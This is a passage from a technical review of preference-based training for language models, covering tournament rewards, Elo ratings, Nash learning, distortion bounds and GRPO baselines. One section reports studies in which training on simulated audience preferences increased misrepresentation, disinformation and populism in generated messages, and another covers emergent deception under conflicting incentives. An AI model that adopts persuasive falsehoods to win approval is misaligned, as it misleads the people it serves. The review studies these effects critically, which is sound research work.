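| Every answer against one anchor answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

A random draw can make good answers knock each other out early. In a knockout of eight, the best two answers meet in the first round one time in seven. The loser then finishes fifth at best, with a reward of at most 0.43. That is below the group's mean of 0.5, so training discourages the second-best answer. Seeding avoids this by first comparing every answer with the anchor, which is the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. The bracket then pairs the highest seed with the lowest. If the judge is consistent, an unlucky draw only adds noise, because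 better answers still earn more over many draws.

The Swiss system pairs answers that have the same record so far. Hamilton and colleagues use their result to explain an earlier finding that ratings may fail to converge when current ratings determine the pairings. Each change in the ratings changes the match-ups, which moves the balance point. However, in simulations by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 players of changing strength, matched with others of similar rank, Elo's predictions stayed reasonably accurate while those of a more flexible system got much worse.

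In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate of 41.8% on trip planning for their method and 16.4% for GRPO with separately scored answers. But the tournament judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for GRPO saw only the final answer, so we can't attribute the difference to the tournament alone.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, because its methods share a judge and differ in how they turn the judge's verdicts into rewards. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, again with eight answers per prompt. Answers earned a point for each round they survived, and the researchers repeated the tournament up to eight times with new draws. After two passes through the data, the best of ten tournament settings scored 55.09 on a benchmark of research tasks, compared with 50.57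 for rewarding each answer by its win rate over all the others.

Much of that gap may come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results, as companies do when they choose their best private version for the Arena. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the win-rate method. Results also varied erratically with the number of repeats. With three repeats, a one-against-one knockout scored 52.28 after the first pass and 47.81 after the second, while with four it went from 46.33 to 55.04. Each figure comes from a single run, and extra repeats should mainly reduce noise, so these swings suggest that chance differences between training runs explain a good deal of the variation.

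### Weak, narrow and closely related pools

Like best-of-N pairs, rank rewards have the same spread for every prompt. With eight answers, the method of Zhang and colleagues always gives the winner an advantage of +1.53 and the last-placed answer −1.53. If all eight travel plans break the user's budget, the least bad one is reinforced as strongly as the best plan in a strong group. This is useful if that plan is better than the others, since a weak model has to start improving from poor answers.

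When the pool is narrow, Elo-style ratings magnify trivial differences. The argument for tournaments is that, as a model improves, answers scored separately get similar scores, until the differences are mostly noise in the judge's scoring. Ranking spreads the answers out again, but this helps only if the judge can tell which is better. If the answers differ only in tone or length, training reinforces whichever tone or length the judge prefers, whereas scoring them separately would produce no update if the scores tied.

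Rating a model against weak opponents has a different drawback. Lopsided matches carry little information, so the ratings mostly measure how reliably a model avoids upsets, as with player 3 above. A dependable but unremarkable model can outrank one that would beat it head to head.

When the pool consists of the model's own answers, the average rank reward is 0.5 at both the start and end of training, so it cannot show whether the model is improving. Yang and colleagues therefore judge progress by outside tests.

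Such a pool also changes as the policy changes. Suppose A, B and C in the earlier cycle are styles of answer. If 80% of a policy's answers are in style B and 10% in each of the others, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 32.5%, so training shifts the policy towards A. Once A is common, C wins most often, and once C is common, B does. The policy can keep cycling through the styles while its judge's preferences stay the same. A KL penalty can reduce this cycling, and Nash learning is designed to find a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time.

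Answers from the same model, or from closely related models, also tend to share faults. If every answer in the group cites a source that doesn't exist, ranking them can't penalise the false citation, and the best-written answer still gets a positive advantage. Training then makes that answer more probable, including its false citation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tournament rewards do not identify specific factual errors, and suggest combining them with separate fact checks.

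## Rewarding victory over rival answers

Elo ratings and tournament ranks convert wins into another number before training uses them. A developer can instead make winning itself the objective. On a given prompt, the win rate of a policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\mu$ is

$$W(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. "Maximise the win rate" is an incomplete instruction until the developer names $\mu$. The opponent could be a fixed model, the reference policy or the policy itself, and this choice can change which answers training favours.

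### Fixed opponents

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) sets two conditions for a measure that judges a model from comparisons alone. The measure must rise when people more often prefer an answer over the same rival, and it must weight prompts, answers and rivals by how often they occur. The paper proves that only win rates meet both conditions, including versions that apply an increasing function $h$ to each preference probability before averaging. The developer still chooses the opponent and $h$.

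An answer's reward against a fixed opponent is its Borda score, with the opponent's answers as the comparison distribution. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, A does best against a reference policy that mostly answers B, so training against this reference without a KL penalty produces a policy that always answers A. A rival that always answered C would beat the trained policy three times out of four.

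Zhang and Ranganath show that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the same answers are best against every opponent. The opponent's strength still matters under a KL penalty, because win rates flatten out near 100%. Suppose two answers have scores of 4 and 6. They win 98.2% and 99.8% of the time against an opponent with a score of 0, but 50% and 88% of the time against an opponent with a score of 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 1.2 when the opponent is weaker and by 45 when it is stronger.

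The function $h$ can change the ranking too. Suppose answer A wins 99% of the time against half of the opponent's answers and 40% against the rest, while B wins 65% against all of them. A has the higher average win rate (69.5%), but B has the higher average logarithm, because taking logarithms lowers A's score on its weak half more than it raises A's score on its strong half, relative to B. Standard reward-model training corresponds to averaging log-odds, provided the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

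These choices may matter less in practice than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly maximise win rate are hard to optimise, so they performed worse than the theory suggests. They also found that a run's success at optimising its objective predicted its performance better than the version of the objective did.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

When a policy competes against itself, its overall win rate is always exactly ½, because each pair of answers is equally likely to come up in either order. Training therefore cannot increase that rate. Some answers can still win more often than others against the policy's own answers, so training can still change the policy, but it may never settle if the answers beat each other in a cycle.

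Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2023, looks for a policy that holds up against the strongest available rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} W(\pi, \pi').$$

A rival can always copy the policy and draw, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above ½. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees ½. The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Two copies of it playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

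For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no KL penalty, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of winning instead of picking a single winner, and the probabilities are chosen so that no other lottery has a positive average majority margin over it. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn, who published on it in 1984.

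If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A, it picks A even when the pool holds enough copies of C to make a Bradley–Terry fit rank B above A. As with majority-vote labels, the 40% have no influence on the result.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides its probability among several answers. In the earlier example, 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, so the winning margins are 1, 3 and 7 votes. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Nash learning therefore gives A 27% of the time (3/11), B 64% (7/11) and C 9% (1/11). Against this mix, a rival that always answered A would beat B by 1 vote seven times in eleven and lose to C by 7 votes one time in eleven,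 so it would break even on average. The Borda rule ranks C first on the same votes, but the lottery gives C the lowest probability.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that cycles can come from a single judge as well as from a group of voters, if the judge prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. Mixing then avoids an arbitrary choice, but two users who ask the same question may get different answers, which is easier to accept for a poem than for advice on a tax return.

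Exact duplicates do no harm. If a copy of C joins the 23-voter example, C and its copy share C's 9%, and A and B keep their probabilities. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-duplicate can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose a paraphrase of C does exactly as well as C against A and B, but 50.1% of people prefer it to the original. The trivial difference in wording gives the paraphrase the whole 9% and leaves the original with nothing, though A and B are unaffected in this case.

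A KL penalty smooths this jump. The best reply to a fixed opponent follows the exponential formula, with the win rate as the reward. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{W(y, \pi^*)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $W(y, \pi^*)$ is the win rate of answer $y$ against the finished policy. The paraphrase's win rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the original's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability grows by at most 1% more.

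For a short list of answers, a linear program finds the lottery exactly. Language models have too many possible answers for this, so developers use self-play, training the policy against opponents built from its own earlier versions. Colaço Carr and colleagues write that such methods consistently outperform scalar rewards in short interactions, whereas Zhang and Ranganath report optimisation problems. For long interactions, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal, under standard conditions on how states follow one another. They also give an algorithm whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations.

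### How much usefulness can comparisons lose?

Nash learning uses only people's choices, which don't directly show how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce people's average utility. They assume each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half of the achievable average utility.

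Each person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$, where $\eta$ is the sharpness of choices. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for sharpness, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) At $\eta = 0$, every choice is a coin flip. At $\eta \approx 4.6$, a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. When choices are very sharp, they show which answer a person prefers but almost nothing about how strongly.

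Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\eta \approx 4.6$ and 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, a member of the minority picks it 99% of the time, and a member of the majority picks the other answer 61% of the time. These tendencies cancel, so every pair of answers splits the population 50–50. The special answer can't be identified from the data, even though its average utility is 0.187 and that of each other answer is 0.081. This happens because the minority's utility gap is ten times as large as the majority's but moves a person's choice only about four times as far from 50%.

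Pushing this construction to its limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}} = \big(\tfrac12 + o(1)\big)\,\eta,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $\eta$ grows. At $\eta \approx 4.6$ the bound is 2.34.

Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, and the proof is short. Between utility gaps of 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line joining its two ends. It follows that, for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

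$$\sigma(\eta(u - v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \frac12}{\eta}.$$

Let $\pi_N$ be the Nash policy and $\pi_U$ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. No permitted rival beats $\pi_N$, so $\pi_N$ has a win rate of at least ½ against $\pi_U$. Averaging the inequality over people and answers gives $0 \le L\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi_U)$, where $U$ is average utility. Therefore $U(\pi_U)/U(\pi_N) \le L/\ell$, which equals the bound above. The argument uses no facts about how developers sampled the pairs, so with unlimited data the guarantee holds for any sampling that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

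Standard preference training, which includes both reward models and DPO in this analysis, has weaker guarantees.

| Setting | Nash learning | Standard preference training |
|---|---|---|
| No KL constraint | $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\,\eta$ | between $(1 - o(1))\,\eta$ and $O(\eta^2)$ |
| KL constraint | $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\,\eta$ | at least exponential in $\eta$ |
| KL constraint, correlated pairs | $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\,\eta$ | no bound |

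The exponential case arises when the comparison pool differs greatly from what the policy can produce. Suppose again that $\eta \approx 4.6$, and that 99% of the pool is answer C, with A and B at 0.5% each. For 96% of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth nothing. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth nothing. 70% of people would choose A over B. But A and B are almost always compared with C, and B wins 4.9% of those comparisons while A wins 4.6%, so the reward model scores B above A.

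This wouldn't matter if the policy could give answer C. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and almost never gives C, and the KL constraint lets the trained policy choose freely between A and B but not reach C. Standard training then settles on B, which has an average utility of 0.04, even though A's is 0.21. The gap widens quickly as choices get sharper, and at $\eta = 10$, in a similar population, A's average utility is about 500 times B's. Nash learning picks A because its opponent is under the same constraint and can't reach C either.

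The bounds for Nash learning assume accurate preference probabilities for every pair. In this example, only one comparison in 20,000 is between A and B, so estimating their preference probability accurately would require a very large dataset or a preference model that generalises well from other pairs.

Correlated pairs make the problem worse because different answers face different opponents. The ratings section described a player who met only the weakest opponent and ended up rated far above a slightly better player. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a mixed population, a suitable choice of pairs can make the loss from standard training arbitrarily large at any sharpness. They are therefore concerned about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

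These results are all worst cases, for populations and comparison pools designed to cause problems, so they do not predict the loss in an ordinary training run. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do under a KL constraint when the comparison pool matches the reference policy. The two roughly match when developers sample both answers from the model they are about to train. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine the mismatch between pool and reference policy for standard training with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle describes the method as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

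A policy can also have good average utility while serving one group badly. If half of the users value only answer A and the other half only B, any single mixture gives an average utility of ½, while giving each user their favourite gives 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to policies that know which groups a user belongs to. They prove that one such policy can meet the optimal bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap, with only one comparison per user. The number of users required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

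They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 for the group-aware version. A distortion of 1.28 means losing only 22% of the achievable utility. Comparing four coffees is a much easier problem than comparing open-ended text, but the result suggests that distortion in real populations can be far lower than in the worst case.

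### Competing for simulated audiences

The distortion results measure success by people's utilities. A message can also win because its audience cannot tell that it is false. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on audience preferences encourages such messages.

They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 training items per task, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one.

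Rejection fine-tuning discarded the less popular message and trained the model to imitate the one that most of the audience chose. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per task.

Both methods made messages more popular, though usually only slightly. Win rates against the untrained model exceeded 50% by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points in elections and by 2.4 to 7.5 on social media. In sales, the margin was about 6 points for Llama and at most 0.5 for Qwen. The researchers checked only one case with people, who chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

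GPT-4o also checked every message for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking.

| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
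| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one example, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29% with text feedback even though its posts became more popular.

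The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute rates. El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, means about 49 posts in 1,024 instead of 17. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is about five extra pitches. Sales rose almost not at all alongside it, so it is weak evidence that deception won customers.

Some of the headline pairings also combine results from different runs. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's vote share rose 2.4 points in that run.

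El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by demographic data, such as age and income, instead of life stories. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. On social media, disinformation rose in one of four runs and fell in the other three. The effect on populism and misrepresentation therefore looks fairly robust, while the effect on disinformation depends on the audience.

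The study does not show that relative rewards caused any of this, because no model was trained on absolute scores. To isolate the effect of comparison, the researchers could have had the same audience rate each message alone and trained another copy of the model on the higher-rated message in each pair. An audience that cannot check a claim about silicone may reward it whether it sees messages alone or side by side. Side-by-side judging might strengthen the effect by drawing attention to the bolder message, but that is a separate hypothesis. Training a further copy on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change comes from fine-tuning a model on its own output.

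The audience's criterion may matter more than competition itself. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase how often models deceived without being told to. Training on the most honest of several answers significantly reduced it. This method also makes answers compete, but it judges them on honesty. The experiments covered only a few open-weight models and modest numbers of conversations, so they could have missed a small increase from the company-favouring training.

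## Subtracting the group's average reward

GRPO compares a policy's answers with one another, as self-play does, but it does not need a judge to choose between them. A verifier or reward model scores each answer separately. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. The subtraction alone does not change which policy is best, and it scales the average update by a constant, but it does affect what training can learn from any single group.

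### From a group to an update

For each prompt, the policy generates $G$ answers, often 8 or 16. Answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is $r_i - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all $G$ rewards. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

Including $r_i$ in $\mu$ only rescales the advantage, as Han and Hu showed. The comparison is with the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, which does not depend on answer $i$ and so leaves the average update unchanged. A method called RLOO uses this baseline. Bay and Yearick prove in one line that the two advantages are proportional. The rewards sum to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

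$$r_i - \mu = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The average update is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient of the expected reward, or half of it for groups of two answers and seven-eighths for groups of eight. If every group has the same size, a slightly higher learning rate corrects for this. Adam, the usual optimiser, already removes most of the difference because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers who switch to the leave-one-out baseline to expect a result that is "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

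The factor does matter if group sizes vary, because a prompt with two answers then counts about half as much as one with 16. It also matters if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because the factor then shrinks the rewards but not the penalty. With eight answers, the penalty acts as if $\beta$ were 8/7 as large.

Writing $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $i$ more probable, we can also express the update as a sum over pairs:

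$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)\,s_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

Statisticians call averages of this kind U-statistics. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to prove that, as groups grow, GRPO becomes equivalent to an algorithm that uses the policy's true expected reward as its baseline.

### The best of four bad answers

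Subtracting the group's average leaves only the differences between rewards, so groups with rewards of {−10, −9, −9, −8} and {8, 9, 9, 10} both have advantages of {−1, 0, 0, +1}. In the first group, training reinforces an answer with a reward of −8 because the other three scored lower.

Absolute rewards also reinforce the least bad answer on average. Suppose the policy gives the four bad answers with equal probability, and each has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. With no baseline, sampling the −8 answer lowers its logit by 6, but sampling either −9 answer raises it by 2.25, and sampling the −10 answer raises it by 2.5, so the average change is +0.25. This happens because the policy has to give some answer, so making the others less probable makes this one more probable. Subtracting the group's average also leaves the best policy for the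 prompt unchanged, since adding a constant to every reward cannot change which policy is best.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that a real training run reinforced some failed answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to rate two solutions to a problem, with a reward of 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct one higher and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a failure with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of all answers were failures with positive advantages.

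They propose using zero as the baseline whenever the group's mean is negative, so that a failure never has a positive advantage. They acknowledge that GRPO's estimates are unbiased across all possible groups. But a group's mean is too low about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group, and they believe inflated advantages do more harm during training than deflated ones. In the earlier experiment by Chung and colleagues, a higher baseline stopped a policy from settling on a mediocre action, which gives this view some support.

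The benefits were small. After training on coding problems, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.5% on coding and rose from 60.2% to 61.7% on maths. After training on maths, it fell from 63.0% to 61.5% on maths and rose from 47.0% to 47.2% on coding. The test sets had only 196 coding problems and 157 maths problems, so each change amounts to about three problems at most.

If a developer does not want training to prefer one kind of failure to another, it is simpler to give both the same reward. If one gets −1 and the other −2, the first ranks higher whatever baseline is subtracted.

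### Answers missing from the group

A more serious problem arises when the policy rarely gives the better answer. Suppose "I don't know" gets a reward of 0 and every wrong answer gets −9. The policy says "I don't know" 4% of the time and otherwise gives one of several wrong answers. A group of four answers then contains no "I don't know" 85% of the time. Such a group leaves the logit of "I don't know" unchanged, because the group's advantages sum to zero, so their effects on answers outside the group cancel. When "I don't know" appears once, its advantage is +6.75 and its logit rises by 1.69.

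A fixed baseline of zero would instead raise the logit by 0.36 in every group without an "I don't know", because each wrong answer would become less probable. The average change per group would be 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the group mean, a difference that reflects the usual factor of 3/4. Apart from that factor, the two baselines give almost the same average update, but with the group mean it comes in a few large steps. A short run that happens not to sample "I don't know" may therefore miss the update entirely.

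The fixed baseline also raises the logits of unsampled nonsense, so it can't reliably substitute for sampling good answers. In a real model, answers share parameters, so a group also affects answers that resemble the sampled ones. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) make the general point that, with right-or-wrong rewards, no version of these algorithms can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

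### Silent groups

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. If answers are simply right or wrong and the pass rate is $p$, the probability of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers, the chance that all receive the same reward is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 10%, and 92% at 1%. Subtracting the average then leaves no reward signal, but the group may still change the policy because a KL penalty can move the policy towards the reference policy, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out.

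Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 maths problems, to estimate how common silent groups are. Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each problem 64 times. They estimated that 59% of groups of four would be silent, 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%.

On 11.2% of the problems, the model was either always right or always wrong, and Bay and Yearick treat these as silent at any group size. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% would still produce 64 wrong answers in a row 53% of the time. As training proceeds, more groups become silent because the model gets every answer right on more prompts. In a simulated run that started from the Big-Math pass rates, the share of silent groups rose towards 100%.

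### The bias in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that are not silent, or mixed groups. The current version states that the bias is conditional on the group being mixed, and that the average error across all groups is zero.

Let $\hat{A}_i = r_i - \mu$ be the measured advantage and $A_i = r_i - p$ the true one, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Their theorem is that

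$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i - A_i \mid \text{mixed}\big] = \frac{p(1-p)\big[p^{G-1} - (1-p)^{G-1}\big]}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

The error is negative for hard prompts ($p < \tfrac12$), zero at $p = \tfrac12$, and positive for easy prompts. On a hard prompt, most groups in which every answer gets the same reward are entirely wrong, so leaving them out raises the average share of right answers in the remaining groups. This makes the baseline too high and the advantages too low.

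They also calculate how often the advantages are too low. In mixed groups of two to eight answers, the probability is more than 63% for pass rates below 50% and more than 78% for those below 25%, averaging over pass rates spread evenly within each range. Below 12.5%, the advantages are always too low, because a mixed group of eight or fewer has at least one right answer and therefore a mean of at least 12.5%. The results for easy prompts mirror these, with advantages that are too high.

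These probabilities assume a known pass rate, but a developer sees only the group. Yang and colleagues took two maths datasets and selected from each 50 prompts that a model had answered correctly once in eight attempts. They then sampled 128 answers to each prompt. The pass rate was below one in eight for 24 of the prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, so in most cases the group's mean did not overestimate the pass rate. A group with one right answer may come from a hard prompt or from an easier one on which the model was unlucky.

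### A hard prompt with eight answers

If a prompt has a pass rate of 10% and answers are sampled in groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain only wrong answers and so give no learning signal. In the other groups, the mean reward averages 0.176 instead of 0.1, so the measured advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. In an all-wrong group, each measured advantage is 0 but the true one is −0.1, so the measured advantage is too high by 0.1. The two errors cancel when weighted by how often each kind of group occurs.

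The average advantages of right and wrong answers are more informative.

| Answer | True advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.0875 | −0.168 |

In mixed groups, a right answer's average advantage is 0.79 rather than 0.90, which Yang and colleagues describe as an underestimate. The shortfall comes from the constant factor of 7/8, which applies to every prompt. Excluding silent groups raises the average only very slightly, because a right answer's group is silent only if the other seven answers are also right, which has a probability of one in ten million. Wrong answers receive too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in silent ones, which averages out to 7/8 of the true value.

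The table shows the effect on training for a policy with one parameter, the log-odds of a right answer. It compares updates that use the group's mean reward as the baseline with updates that use the true pass rate.

| Right answers out of 8 | Probability | Update with the group's mean | Update with the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.188 | 0.210 |
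| 3 | 3.3% | 0.234 | 0.310 |
| 4 or more | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Average | | 0.079 | 0.090 |

The averages differ by exactly the factor of 7/8, so the conditional bias does not change the direction of the expected update or the relative weight of prompts. It does change how the update is spread across groups, but this effect is small here. With the two columns on the same scale, the group's mean gives updates with a standard deviation only 2% higher. A perfect baseline would also gain little from silent groups, which contribute about 5% of the average in the last column.

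Replacing groups whose answers all get the same reward with groups from new prompts makes the average step larger but doesn't change the relative weight of prompts. Resampling the same prompt until its answers get different rewards would change that weight.

### A correction based on past accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's accuracy across recent batches and updates it faster when the estimate has been fluctuating. A group counts as hard if its mean reward $\mu$ is below $C$ and easy if it is above. In both cases, the method multiplies the advantage of a right answer by $\lambda e^{C-\mu}$ and that of a wrong answer by $\lambda e^{\mu-C}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

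Suppose $C = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1.3$ and one answer in eight is right. The correction raises the right answer's advantage from 0.875 to 1.66 and moves each wrong answer's from −0.125 to −0.11. If the true pass rate is 10%, a right answer's advantage should be 9 times the size of a wrong answer's. It is 7 times the size before the correction and about 15 times after, so the correction overshoots. Yang and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the bias for suitable values of $\lambda$, but the suitable range varies from prompt to prompt, and they use one value throughout.

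Davis and Recht consider right-or-wrong rewards where an answer's weight depends only on its own reward and the number of right answers among the others. They show that the expected update for a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate multiplied by a number that depends only on the pass rate and the group size. The correction meets these conditions once $C$ is fixed for a batch, so on average it changes how much each prompt counts. With eight answers, $C = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 1$, it multiplies the average mean-centred update by 1.55 at a pass rate of 10%, 1.03 at 50% and 1.09 at 90%. Subtracting the mean alone creates no such difference between pass rates, so the correction has none to remove.

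### What explains the gains

The correction improved results when Yang and colleagues added it to GRPO and two related methods, using two Qwen models and one Llama model. Average scores on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points across the nine combinations of method and model, and scores on two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. In five repeated runs with GRPO and the smaller Qwen model, the gain was statistically significant on every maths benchmark.

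| Training method | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with 8 answers | 46.5 |
| GRPO with 16 answers | 47.0 |
| Correction with $\lambda = 1.3$ | 48.7 |
| Correction with $\lambda = 1$ | 47.4 |
| Correction with $C$ fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | 47.8–48.1 |
| Correction on hard prompts only | 48.2 |
| Correction, with the same number of generated tokens as GRPO | 48.0 |

Removing the conditional bias probably doesn't explain the gain. At a pass rate of 10%, doubling the group to 16 answers shrinks the average error in mixed groups from 0.076 to 0.023, yet it raised the score by only 0.5 points. The history also matters little, since a fixed threshold gave most of the benefit. Longer answers may account for part of the gain, which fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points when both methods generated the same number of tokens.

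Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.3 added 1.3 points, which is harder to explain. $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage by the same number, which should make little difference with the Adam-type optimiser in these experiments, except through the cap on gradient size. The headline results match those for $\lambda = 1.3$, the best of seven values on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from choosing the value that scored best on them.

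Extra weight on hard prompts is the most plausible cause of the rest. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the two hardest of five levels and made little difference on the others. The extra weight also makes reliable marking more important. When the researchers reversed the marks on some hard prompts, the correction's advantage over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) adds that a rare right answer may be a lucky guess, in which case extra weight reinforces poor reasoning.

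A direct test would multiply the advantages of a prompt's right and wrong answers by the same factor, chosen to match the correction's average weighting. If this gave the same gain, the benefit would come from which prompts the correction emphasises. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

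## Dividing by the group's spread when answers are right or wrong

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not how the answers to each prompt are ranked. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, maximises average accuracy. GRPO gives more weight to progress on prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves.

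### The update from one group

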